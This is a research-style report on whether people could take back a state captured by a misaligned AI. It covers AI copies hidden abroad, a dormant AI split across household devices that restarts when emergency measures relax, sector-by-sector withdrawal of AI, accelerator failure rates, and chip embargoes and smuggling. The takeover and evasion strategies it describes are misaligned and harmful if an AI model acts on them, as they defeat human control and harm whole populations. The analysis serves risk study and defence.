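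Running a model also takes much less hardware than training it. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train but only a few to run. If each running copy needs eight, the hypothetical captured state with 10,000 accelerators could run 1,250 copies, and it could still run 625 after losing half its accelerators. A foreign accomplice with a single rack of equipment could run one more.

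Barnett identifies fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and judges how easily they could undo each one.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued progress in algorithms; new training methods, or models that gain ability by running for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of autonomous models |
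| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international inspection; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

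These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and they concern governments that want to stop companies and other states from building more powerful AI. Barnett does not discuss captured states. He rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, meaning that nobody could get the copies back. That rating does not cover whether an AI could be removed from a government. All five developments he rates as almost irreversible concern knowledge or software, which are easy to copy. He rates losing track of hardware as difficult to reverse, though he adds that a very wide spread of chips might be impossible to undo in practice.

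A copy could also lie dormant. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights across many household devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When people relax their emergency measures, the program restarts the AI, which now knows why its first attempt failed. The AI would run very slowly, and it would first need access to a great many devices. Still, people could not safely end a cut-off just because the AI showed no activity. He thinks the surest remedy is to leave the emergency measures in place indefinitely or to replace the affected computers and networks, but he doubts anyone would do this except after a near-existential disaster.

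Still, a copy of the AI on a rented server in another country doesn't command any police. To regain power, it would have to get money and chips and deceive people again, in places where the authorities were now looking for it. Because there are few large data centres and advanced chip factories, governments could limit how far the copies grew even if they couldn't find them all.

Copying also makes control that is spread across an open economy harder to end. Any model that large parts of the economy rely on would already run in many data centres, often in several countries. *Axios' The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes (2026)* points out that no single switch can shut off AI, because a strong system runs across many computers. In the RAND exercise, the players eventually learned that uncontrolled AI agents had launched the attack and spread through networks worldwide,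 and many thought an effective response might then be nearly impossible. People who retook a captured state could replace its government's computers, but nobody could replace all the computers in the world. This advantage disappears if the captured state's AI has already sent copies abroad, which it would have strong reason to do early.

### Withdrawing AI one sector at a time

Many people in a pluralistic economy can each take back a part of it, although there is no single ruler to free. A bank can change its software without the hospitals' agreement. A court can stop one agency from using a model while the others carry on. The staff of a company that never automated can train the staff of one that did.

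The American military's removal of one company's AI gives some idea of how embedding an AI in other systems slows its removal. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift limits on military use. Anthropic said the military could misuse the model for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon meant to remove the company's products by the end of August but took longer because Claude ran inside several systems, including a platform for analysing intelligence. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) put the delay at more than a month.

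Other suppliers were ready to step in. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April, generals were calling small AI companies they had previously overlooked. The Pentagon also expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying that the change had no operational impact. Palantir runs the intelligence platform in question, so he had an interest in saying this.

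Courts disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Two weeks later the Pentagon was still preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal appeals court then upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Independent courts that can stop a government from misusing its power over AI could also delay the removal of an AI that really was dangerous.

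This episode is good evidence that a large organisation can replace one AI model within about eight months. It is much weaker evidence that such an organisation could do without AI, because the Pentagon handed the work to other AI systems. Anthropic fought the decision in court, but nobody has suggested that the model itself tried to prevent its replacement. If every available replacement were misaligned too, the same eight-month switch would achieve very little.

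Even so, a captured state would probably lack the Pentagon's options. If one system ran everything, a ruler who stopped trusting it would have no replacement and few officials who remembered how to do the work. Forethought makes a related argument against putting all advanced AI development into one national project. When several developers have AI of similar ability, their systems can monitor each other, but with only one developer, the government and the army depend on a single point of failure. This monitoring helps only if the systems do not share the same hidden aims.

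The entanglement argument can still apply to a society with many independent institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki explain how people could keep formal control of an AI system and still be unable to switch it off. A hospital might have the legal right to switch off an AI system, and its staff might have the key to the server room, but they could not use either without another way to run the wards. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think this is inevitable, because separate backup systems, staff who keep their skills and rehearsed changeovers would all make it easier to switch the AI off. Barnett likewise rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, one step short of almost impossible.

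Gruetzemacher calls the gradual loss of skills and oversight "slow capture". For losses of control that no AI intends, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic stops like those that halt share trading in a crash. They should work well when AI systems react to each other too fast for people to follow, because cutting the link between the systems ends the problem. They seem less suited to slow capture, since no sudden event would trigger them. A society would have to decide to withdraw AI while everything still appeared to be working.

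Withdrawing AI one sector at a time could make that decision bearable. As an invented example, suppose an economy has ten equal sectors, and removing AI from a sector cuts its output by a third for one year. If people removed AI from all ten at once, the country would lose a third of its output that year, and some people might starve. If they removed it from one sector a year, the country would lose about 3 per cent each year for ten years. The total loss would be the same, but people could import food, retrain workers and learn from the first sectors.

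The slower plan gives a hostile AI ten years to respond. If the systems in the other nine sectors worked together, they could cut off the cleared sector's credit or persuade its managers to let AI back in. Like Davidson's reply, the plan therefore works much better against drift than against a misaligned AI that took control deliberately. But a captured state could not remove AI gradually like this, because the AI would choose which sectors to give up.

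### Where the two cases disagree

People on both sides could accept that a captured state would begin with imported chips and that its AI would be hard to remove while the imports continued. No historical record can settle how well an AI could hide behind a ruler or how many copies it could keep abroad. Evidence does exist on five other questions that divide them:

1. **How fast does computing hardware fail?** If most accelerators wore out within a few years, a cut-off would soon weaken the AI. If a careful owner could keep enough of them running for decades, outsiders would have to maintain the cut-off through many changes of government.
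2. **Can outsiders keep chips and spare parts out?** A model that runs on a few processors might survive on a small amount of smuggling, though the machines that police a whole country would need much more.
3. **What happens to autocracies that run short of fuel and power?** The case for easy recovery is stronger if shortages have often brought such governments down. If rulers have usually kept what they needed and let everyone else go without, an AI could do the same.
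4. **Does the loss of a few vital plants stop an economy?** If firms usually find substitutes, the captured state's weak points matter less than they appear to, although a closed state may be worse at finding substitutes than an open one.
5. **How soon could an AI do without outside supply?** A cut-off can work only if the AI's hardware and stocks run out before it learns to replace them itself.

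## How fast computing hardware wears out without replacements

After a complete cut-off, a captured state could not replace accelerators that failed unless it had a stockpile, a smuggler or its own fab. Records from large computing centres suggest that its stock would shrink slowly. Most imply that fewer than 10 per cent of accelerators fail each year, although one supercomputer temporarily had an annual failure rate of more than 20 per cent. Even at that rate, an AI that rationed its chips could probably keep a small country under surveillance for more than a decade.

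### What breaks in a data centre

An accelerator can't work without other hardware. It shares a circuit board with its memory, inside a server that also holds ordinary processors, drives, power supplies and network cards. Optical cables connect the servers, and fans or pumped liquid cool them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists what interrupted a training job on about 32,000 graphics processors (GPUs) at Meta. The GPUs' memory caused 23 per cent of the interruptions, devices on the servers' internal connections 18 per cent, and faulty calculation by the GPUs themselves only 7 per cent. Network switches and cables accounted for 5 per cent, drives for 4 per cent and cooling for well under 1 per cent. The list has no separate entry for power supplies. Much of the rest was software trouble and maintenance.

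Parts of a big cluster fail often even when each one is durable. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links, one fails roughly every 26 minutes.

*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs where software predicts which machines are about to fail. Staff move work off a flagged machine, then test the machine and return it to service if they find nothing wrong. If they confirm a fault, they repair the machine or send the faulty part back to its maker.

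A captured state could not send broken hardware back to the manufacturer, and this might matter a great deal. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. At those rates, a state that could repair nothing would lose 22 to 46 per cent of its stock in a year. The actual loss would be lower, since local technicians could fix many machines by swapping parts. But published loss rates come from places where the manufacturer is easy to reach, so they may understate the losses in a captured state.

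Swapping parts between servers can keep many more of them fully working. In an invented example, each server needs one mainboard and eight accelerators, and after five years 59 per cent of the mainboards and 95 per cent of the accelerators still work. Without swapping, only about 40 per cent of the servers would be fully intact (0.59 × 0.95^8). If technicians moved good accelerators out of servers with dead mainboards, they could run 59 per cent of the servers at full strength and have accelerators to spare. The scarcest part then limits how many servers can run, and it may well be a more ordinary part than an accelerator, such as the mainboard in this example.

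*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that a group at Cambridge and Oxford built entirely from second-hand parts, including the mainboards and memory. It had 128 V100s, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2018. The group stress-tested the GPUs, threw out the weak ones and kept 10 per cent extra as spares. The machine ran language models for a year and would have cost about $22,000 at March 2026 prices.

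### Why an interruption is not a dead chip

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta traced some 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. All the chips work in step in this kind of training, so one fault anywhere stops the whole job. Engineers then restart it from the last saved copy, often with the same chip in place, so the number of interruptions overstates how many chips need replacing.

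ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, logged 38,236 explicit failures on 9,600 GPUs in three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Most of these failures cannot have destroyed a chip, because there were almost four for every GPU and the cluster still spent 97 per cent of its time on useful training.

For 18 weeks, Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues at Nvidia tracked 918 GPUs that were running models for users (*Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, 2026). The software serving the models restarted 5,762 times. In 4,443 cases the GPUs clearly needed no repair, and the rest were ambiguous. The engineers recorded only three episodes that called for resetting a GPU, and a reset does not mean the GPU must be replaced. All the restarts together took up about 0.1 per cent of the cluster's time.

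Restarts have worked less often for other operators. *Leto* (2026) cites a report on 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7 per cent of failures, and another on 256 GPUs in which it fixed 73 per cent. The remaining failures include cases where a chip needed only a reset, so neither figure gives the rate of permanent chip failure.

A widely repeated estimate that about 9 per cent of datacenter GPUs fail each year wrongly counts every interruption as a dead chip. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov's article for the hardware site Tom's Hardware, adds the 148 interruptions that Meta blamed on GPUs to the 72 it blamed on their memory. These 220 events equal 1.3 per cent of the 16,384 chips over 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year.

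### How many chips operators have really lost

The best recent count of GPU failures comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 Nvidia A100s, a model introduced in 2020, over 895 days and 608 newer H100s over 146 days. The A100s produced 14,821 serious errors. Staff replaced four A100s because they would no longer start, and two H100s because their memory had failed beyond repair.

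H100 memory was less reliable than A100 memory. An A100 ran for about 283,000 hours on average between memory errors that the chip couldn't correct, and an H100 for about 89,000, so these errors were 3.2 times as frequent on the H100. Cui and colleagues think the main reason is that the H100 has more memory, 96 gigabytes to the A100's 40. Both chips can replace faulty rows of memory with up to 512 spare rows, so the H100 has fewer spares per gigabyte. Eight attempts to use a spare row failed on the H100s, and none failed on the A100s. The H100 did much better in other respects. The A100s had 3,857 errors in a small control processor and 1,922 in the links between GPUs, while the H100s had three in the control processor and none in the links.

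Delta's chips were young and busy only about half the time, and six replacements are too few for a precise rate. The record is longer for Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of its operation. Titan is also the closest recorded case to a fixed stock of chips, because Nvidia stopped making that GPU model while Titan still depended on it.

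*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, describes how GPUs failed in the Titan supercomputer. For its first two years or so, Titan had about one GPU failure a week. Failures began to climb in the middle of 2015, and at the peak the laboratory was losing 12 of its 18,688 single-GPU nodes a day. The cause was a manufacturing defect in the cards that carried the chips. The chips themselves were fine, but the cards were hard to repair. The laboratory eventually found or ordered replacements for 9,500 GPUs, about half the machine, and gave its most important work priority on the sound GPUs.

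| Source | Accelerators | Period | Lost or failed | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, A100 | 448 | 895 days | 4 replaced | 0.4% |
| Cui and colleagues, H100 | 608 | 146 days | 2 replaced | 0.8% |
| Cao and colleagues, used V100 | 128 | 1 year | 1 failed | 0.8% |
| Zimmer and colleagues, Titan, all replacements | 18,688 | about 6 years | 9,500 replaced | 8.5% |
| Zimmer and colleagues, Titan at its worst | 18,688 | peak of the failures | 12 nodes a day | 23% |

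*Yearly rates calculated from the published counts.*

The 8.5 per cent for Titan is probably too high, since the laboratory replaced many cards before they failed. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the same machine, counts 4,220 GPUs that suffered a first serious failure, or about 4 per cent a year. That is likely too low, because some of the cards removed early would have failed later. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes 30 per cent a year from the same records, because Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. But at that rate, 100,000 GPU-years would have produced about 30,000 failures, far more than the 4,220 counted. The 2.8-year average may leave out the majority of GPUs, which didn't fail.

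Cao and colleagues recorded 58 incidents in the second-hand cluster, which had only 16 servers. Resets fixed 50 of them. The other eight were real hardware failures: five ordinary processors, two network cards and only one GPU. A captured state might therefore run short of common server parts before accelerators, although those parts are also easier to find.

### Where "five to seven years" comes from

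Writers on AI risk sometimes treat the lifetime of a chip as the limit on how long an AI could run without replacements. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone would also be killing itself, partly because GPUs last "about 5-7 years" and only a long human supply chain can replace them. The essay is right that the AI would depend on that supply chain, but the 5-7 year figure could mean three different things.

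In their accounts, companies spread the cost of a server over an assumed useful life, which they have lengthened. Amazon went from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Introl's *GPU Depreciation Strategies* puts the current assumptions at five years for Meta and six for Google and Microsoft. Some independent estimates also rest on these figures. The research group Epoch AI, for example, bases the server lifespans in its data-centre cost model on the companies' depreciation disclosures.

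Chips can also become obsolete while they still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip reaches the end of its economic life when its electricity and cooling cost more than its output will sell for. Warnings in the business press that AI hardware may be worthless in as little as three years, such as Tully's *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (2026), are about this economic value. A captured state could not buy newer chips, so it would keep running the old ones as long as it had the power, though they would need much more of it than newer chips to do the same work. Cao and colleagues estimate that the old V100s cause about four times the carbon emissions of current hardware per token (a fragment of text) with a small model, and over forty times with a larger one, mostly because they use so much more electricity.

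Only physical failure matters for degradation, and the evidence that GPUs fail quickly is thin. Shilov also reported a claim by a Google architect, whose name he could not verify, that busy GPUs survive three years at most. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke traced the claim to an anonymous investor's post. He suspects that it came from a paid interview, which would reward a confident answer. As counterevidence, he cites Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full load, and the Amazon cloud chief's remark in February 2026 that his company had never retired an A100 server. He also notes that more than 95 per cent of GPUs in the coolest part of Titan's cabinets survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from over 90 per cent in the coldest positions to over 60 per cent in the warmest.

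### How long a fixed stock would last

If a state loses the same share *r* of its accelerators every year, the fraction left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table applies this formula to three rates. Four per cent is the lower Titan estimate. Nine per cent is Shilov's figure and is close to the yearly rate at which the laboratory replaced Titan's cards. Twenty per cent is a little below the rate in Titan's worst period.

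| Lost each year | Left after 5 years | Time until 5% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 82% | about 73 years |
| 9% | 62% | about 32 years |
| 20% | 33% | about 13 years |

*Illustrative calculation with a constant rate of loss.*

The hypothetical state that lost half its 10,000 accelerators in three years was losing them at just over 20 per cent a year, a higher rate than is typical in these records.

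The 73-year figure is not a realistic forecast, because solder cracks, capacitors dry out, and nobody has kept an accelerator working for nearly that long. Failure rates can also stay low for years and then jump, as they did on Titan, because chips bought together tend to share defects. If a state lost 4 per cent of its remaining chips a year for five years and 20 per cent a year after that, it would have 5 per cent of its original stock left after about 17 and a half years.

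Heat was the main cause of failure on Titan, and GPUs at the top of a rack failed sooner than those at the bottom. An AI could slow the decline by running its chips cooler and slower and keeping some switched off as spares. Commercial operators seldom do this because an idle chip earns nothing. But a captured state might have worse cooling, dirtier air and an unsteady power supply, and its few remaining technicians might put in little effort.

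### How much computing power policing needs

How useful 5 per cent is depends on the work. Training a large new model would suffer first, because it needs thousands of chips working at the same time. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and then takes up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves only 44 per cent of the time for training unless engineers redesign the process. Failures disrupt the running of a finished model much less, since each copy needs only a few chips and the other copies keep running when one stops. An AI that cared mostly about staying in power could stop training new models altogether.

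Reading people's messages takes little hardware. Running a small language model of 8 billion parameters, the second-hand cluster processed about 224,000 tokens a second in a test with long inputs. That is about 19 billion tokens a day, or 970 tokens (roughly 700 words) for each person in a country of 20 million. The captured state with 10,000 accelerators could match that rate with 1.3 per cent of its stock, even if all its chips were as old as the V100.

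This is a best case for the AI. On ordinary chat conversations the cluster was about ten times slower, and with a more capable model of 70 billion parameters it processed only about 1,500 tokens a second, or six or seven tokens per person per day. The AI would probably use the small model to screen everything and the larger one to check the few messages that looked suspicious. The small model would miss coded language and wrongly flag many innocent people, though a police state may tolerate false accusations.

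Monitoring cameras takes more computing power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the state has a million cameras and one accelerator can follow 100 of them. Watching them all would take the whole stock of 10,000 accelerators. With 500 left, the AI could watch the 50,000 cameras around the capital, the arsenals and the grain stores, or look at every camera for one minute in twenty. People who couldn't tell which cameras were live would have to be careful near all of them.

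The AI also needs hardware to run itself. If each copy of its main model needs eight accelerators, as in the earlier example, 500 would support 62 copies and leave almost none for cameras or messages. It could look for more chips within the country. Fortune (2025) cites a Yardeni Research note on pooling idle processors in homes, offices and universities, and even a games console has a usable graphics chip. Such a network is slower than a data centre, but a police state could confiscate the machines and put them in one building.

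None of these records covers patrol robots or drones, which have motors, batteries and sensors as well as chips, and which work in the rain among people who may want to break them. So the AI could end up with plenty of computing power to identify dissidents but too few machines to arrest them.

### Better software and growing rivals

Fewer chips can do the same work if the software improves. A state that loses 9 per cent of its accelerators a year can keep its useful capacity steady if its software gets 10 per cent more out of each remaining one every year. If it loses 20 per cent, it needs 25 per cent more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a much larger gain in algorithmic efficiency, about sixfold a year. At that pace, a state that lost a fifth of its chips in a year would still end the year with almost five times the capacity it started with.

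But the sixfold figure is a poor guide to what a captured state could achieve. Such studies usually measure the computing power needed to *train* a model to a given level. For example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. A captured state would care more about the computing power needed to *run* a model, which may fall at a different rate. The gains also came from a worldwide industry with many researchers and many chips for experiments. An AI with a shrinking stock of chips would have to make its own discoveries or copy those of others, and software can't add memory to a chip.

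Even so, the AI would need only a small part of the sixfold gain. Good software can let old chips jointly run a model too large for any one of them. A V100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the 70-billion-parameter model, so Cao and colleagues split the model into as many as 80 stages and passed the work from one GPU to the next. Outsiders who count the surviving accelerators would therefore probably overestimate how much the AI had weakened.

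Meanwhile, the rest of the world would keep buying chips. If foreign computing power grew by 50 per cent a year (an invented figure) and the captured state lost 9 per cent a year, then after five years the state's computing power relative to everyone else's would be about 8 per cent of what it was at the start. Better software would not close this gap if both sides had it, and outsiders would probably have it first.

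Falling behind other countries in computing power does little to help the people inside the state, because more computing power abroad doesn't make their messages and faces harder to process. It matters for defence because foreign governments could use more and more AI systems to search the state's software for flaws, while the AI running the state would have fewer chips to spare for finding and fixing them. The AI could respond by disconnecting its police and weapons from every outside network. Attackers would then need a spy or a disloyal technician to carry their code in by hand.

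## Whether chips and spare parts can be kept out

Technology embargoes usually raise prices and reduce supply, but they seldom stop the trade completely. The remaining trade would help a captured state, which would need few new chips to maintain its computing capacity. If the hypothetical state with 10,000 accelerators lost 9 per cent of them in a year, it would need 900 replacements, or about 113 eight-chip servers, which a few lorries could carry. Outsiders could much more easily keep out the tens of thousands of accelerators the AI would need to expand, or the machines it would need to make its own chips.

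### How an advanced chip is made

No country makes the most advanced chips by itself. The work begins with design, where American companies such as Nvidia are strongest. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) reports that American companies earned 46 per cent of the world's chip design revenue in 2021, more than twice the share of their nearest rivals. Other firms purify quartz, melt it into cylinders of silicon and slice these into thin wafers.

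A lithography machine, or scanner, then uses light to print the circuit onto the wafer, layer by layer. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a modern processor goes through more than 80 of these printing steps. The best scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, made by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. Each EUV scanner has over 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Older immersion scanners focus deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water, and ASML ships about 90 per cent of them.

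Between printing steps, other machines in the fab etch the pattern into the wafer and add layers of material. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea lead in advanced chipmaking. An accelerator also needs fast memory, and Samsung and SK Hynix, another South Korean company, are among the main suppliers. Packaging plants, many of them in Asia, cut up the wafers, join each processor to its memory and test the result.

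A fab also needs its suppliers long after it opens. TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* explains that scanners and etching machines require regular calibration, fresh consumables, software updates and repairs by specialist engineers. According to ASML's *Customer Support* page, the company meets more than 99 per cent of parts requests within 24 hours because it keeps spares close to its customers.

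A state that wanted to make accelerators on its own would have to master every one of these steps. If it could do everything except packaging, it would have wafers but no usable accelerators.

### What China could make alone

China comes closest. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, and it has allowed none since. Chinese fabs instead expose the most detailed layers two, three or four times on immersion scanners, a method called multi-patterning. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, used it to sell chips of the 7-nanometre generation in 2022. (The number is a label for a generation of chips, and smaller numbers are newer.)

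In October 2026, Shilov's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (2026) publicised a count of China's scanners from a September analysis by a consultancy, the Centre for Technology & Statecraft. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) reports that 270 of the 343 are a single ASML model, the NXT:1980i, and another 28 are newer models. The count covers everything delivered since 2012, and WinFuture cautions that nobody is sure how many of the better machines still run. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the number in use at more than 300. If that is right, most of the machines are in use, and "stockpile" is a misleading word for them.

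Chinese companies bought about 179 of the NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 2025 alone. The Netherlands began requiring licences for newer immersion models in 2023 but did not add this one until September 2024, which gave buyers time to stock up. The consultancy's estimates can't be checked directly against ASML's accounts, but the American Enterprise Institute reached almost the same number for 2024 using a different method. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide that year, and Chinese buyers accounted for about 70 per cent of its immersion sales, which implies roughly 90 machines.

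Multi-patterning is slow and wasteful. SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, and as few as one chip in five may work. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's capacity at 1 to 2 per cent of the American-led chip industry's.

That is a severe handicap in a race to build the most powerful AI, but an AI whose only aim was to police a country could manage with far less. The institute calculates that one scanner could in theory make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. If each wafer needs 120 passes and holds 60 large processors, of which 12 work, one scanner could print 240,000 working processors a year. No real scanner comes near this, because machines stop for repairs and the rest of the fab has to keep up. But even 1 per cent of that output, 2,400 processors, would more than replace the 900 accelerators the hypothetical state loses in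 a year.

China already makes many more than this. Huawei, the country's main designer of accelerators, reportedly shipped 800,000 in 2025, though it built most of them from wafers that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. Its target for 2026 was 1.6 million processors, and the American Enterprise Institute expected that China's own scanners could print them.

Chinese companies have also trained large models on these chips. China Telecom used 8,192 Huawei accelerators for every stage of training a model with 285 billion parameters, according to *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026). The delivery company Meituan trained another on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. But computing power is still scarce. The founder of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, called the shortage the biggest constraint on its new model, which he rated 50 out of 100.

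Memory is a weaker point. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory for storage, aims to buy 70 per cent of its chipmaking tools from Chinese suppliers. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) notes that its advanced products still depend on foreign tools. Because a wafer has to pass through every kind of machine, a fab with 70 per cent domestic tools would make less than 70 per cent of its usual output after a cut-off, and might make no chips until someone replaced or repaired the foreign tools.

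China is also trying to build its own scanners. Lee reports that mass production of a Chinese immersion machine is said to have begun, but The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that analysts at the bank UBS think high-volume manufacturing of immersion scanners is two to five years away. They compare China's lithography programme to ASML's in 2004 and expect no usable Chinese EUV machine within ten years. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) reports that the consultancy behind the scanner count sees a 14-year gap between Chinese prototypes and series production.

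### What would stop first without foreign service

The scanners that China already owns are useful only while somebody can maintain them. Supporters of the MATCH Act in the US Congress want to stop foreign companies from doing so. Under the bill, as Faisal (2026) describes it in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, the Netherlands, Japan and other allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions on the fabs of five Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and YMTC. If they refused, American officials would require licences for the allies' own machines. Repairs, software updates and training for machines already in those fabs would end as well. At the end of November 2026, negotiators were trying to attach the bill to the annual defence act before 20 December.

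Production of the most advanced chips would probably decline first. Multi-patterning works only if each exposure lands almost exactly on the one before, and the NXT:1980i scanner can align them to within about 2.5 nanometres. As parts wear and calibration drifts, alignment errors grow and more chips fail. A scanner too inaccurate for AI processors could still print simpler chips for cars or washing machines, because those chips need only one exposure per layer.

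How soon this would happen is uncertain. The American Enterprise Institute says the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often done on site by ASML, so trouble could start within half a year. The Tom's Hardware article *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* raised the possibility that the advanced scanners would stop working within the following year. Both timings assume that Chinese engineers could not take over the maintenance, an assumption that has never been fully tested.

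Partial bans have done less damage than that. In October 2022, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from YMTC after Washington tightened its rules, but the company kept producing and later sold more advanced memory. In 2025, the American toolmaker Applied Materials had to stop maintaining machines for some Chinese customers and expected to lose $400 million in revenue that year, according to TrendForce's *Applied Materials Faces $400M Revenue Loss* (2025). Neither ban shut down China's chip industry. But TrendForce reported that ASML still had employees inside Chinese fabs in July 2024, so those fabs have not yet had to run their scanners without ASML's support.

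Chinese engineers have also learned to copy some foreign tools. SemiWiki's *China's hoard of chip-making tools* quotes a speaker who said a Chinese copy of an etching machine by the American company Lam Research was exact enough to share spare parts with the original. But an etching machine is simpler than a scanner, and TrendForce expects outside repairers to struggle with the precision components and proprietary software of high-end equipment.

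A sudden and complete ban would probably reduce China's output of AI processors within a year but affect older chips much less. A captured China could then strip some of its hundreds of scanners to repair others. By the earlier calculation, a small number of scanners could make enough chips for the police, if etching machines, memory and packaging also remained available.

### The Gulf monarchies

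The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, at the other extreme, are both building enormous AI campuses. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate in Abu Dhabi with American partners, and the Saudi state company Humain plans data centres that will use gigawatts of power. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, describes an arrangement in which the Gulf provides money and energy while the United States supplies the chips, cloud platforms and security rules. Washington also decides how many chips may go there, and in November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 accelerators.

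| Step | Who leads | China | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | American companies | Own accelerators | Early programmes |
| Lithography | ASML | Hundreds of foreign scanners, first home-made ones | Nothing |
| Advanced fabs | TSMC, Samsung | Costly production with many faulty chips | Nothing |
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix | Own makers, partly on foreign tools | Nothing |
| Packaging | Plants across Asia | Large industry, weaker in advanced work | Nothing significant |
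| Servicing | The original toolmakers | Local engineers for some machines | No chipmaking machines to service |

*What each could contribute to making accelerators alone.*

The Gulf states show that a country can own a lot of computing power without being able to replace any of it, although they are too open to trade to represent an isolated dictatorship.

That would still leave an AI with plenty of time. If a state bought 35,000 accelerators and then lost 9 per cent of them every year, it would have about 13,600 left after ten years, even if it could get no new ones. This is more than the hypothetical captured state had at the start.

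Foreigners can withdraw services much faster than chips wear out. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreigner use its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A ruler who automated the civil service with a rented foreign model could lose the model just as suddenly. But a misaligned AI that had taken control would presumably run from a copy inside the country, which a foreign company could not switch off.

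Woodward and Rogoyski also report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI. If both governments cut off a third country, few other places could sell it a large number of accelerators, but if only one of them did, the country could buy from the other. Soliman says the Gulf states could pursue their plans through Beijing without American help, although it would take longer.

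### Smuggled accelerators

Smugglers can get large numbers of chips past an embargo. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is done in secret, but even the lowest figure is about eleven times the 900 chips a year that the hypothetical state would need.

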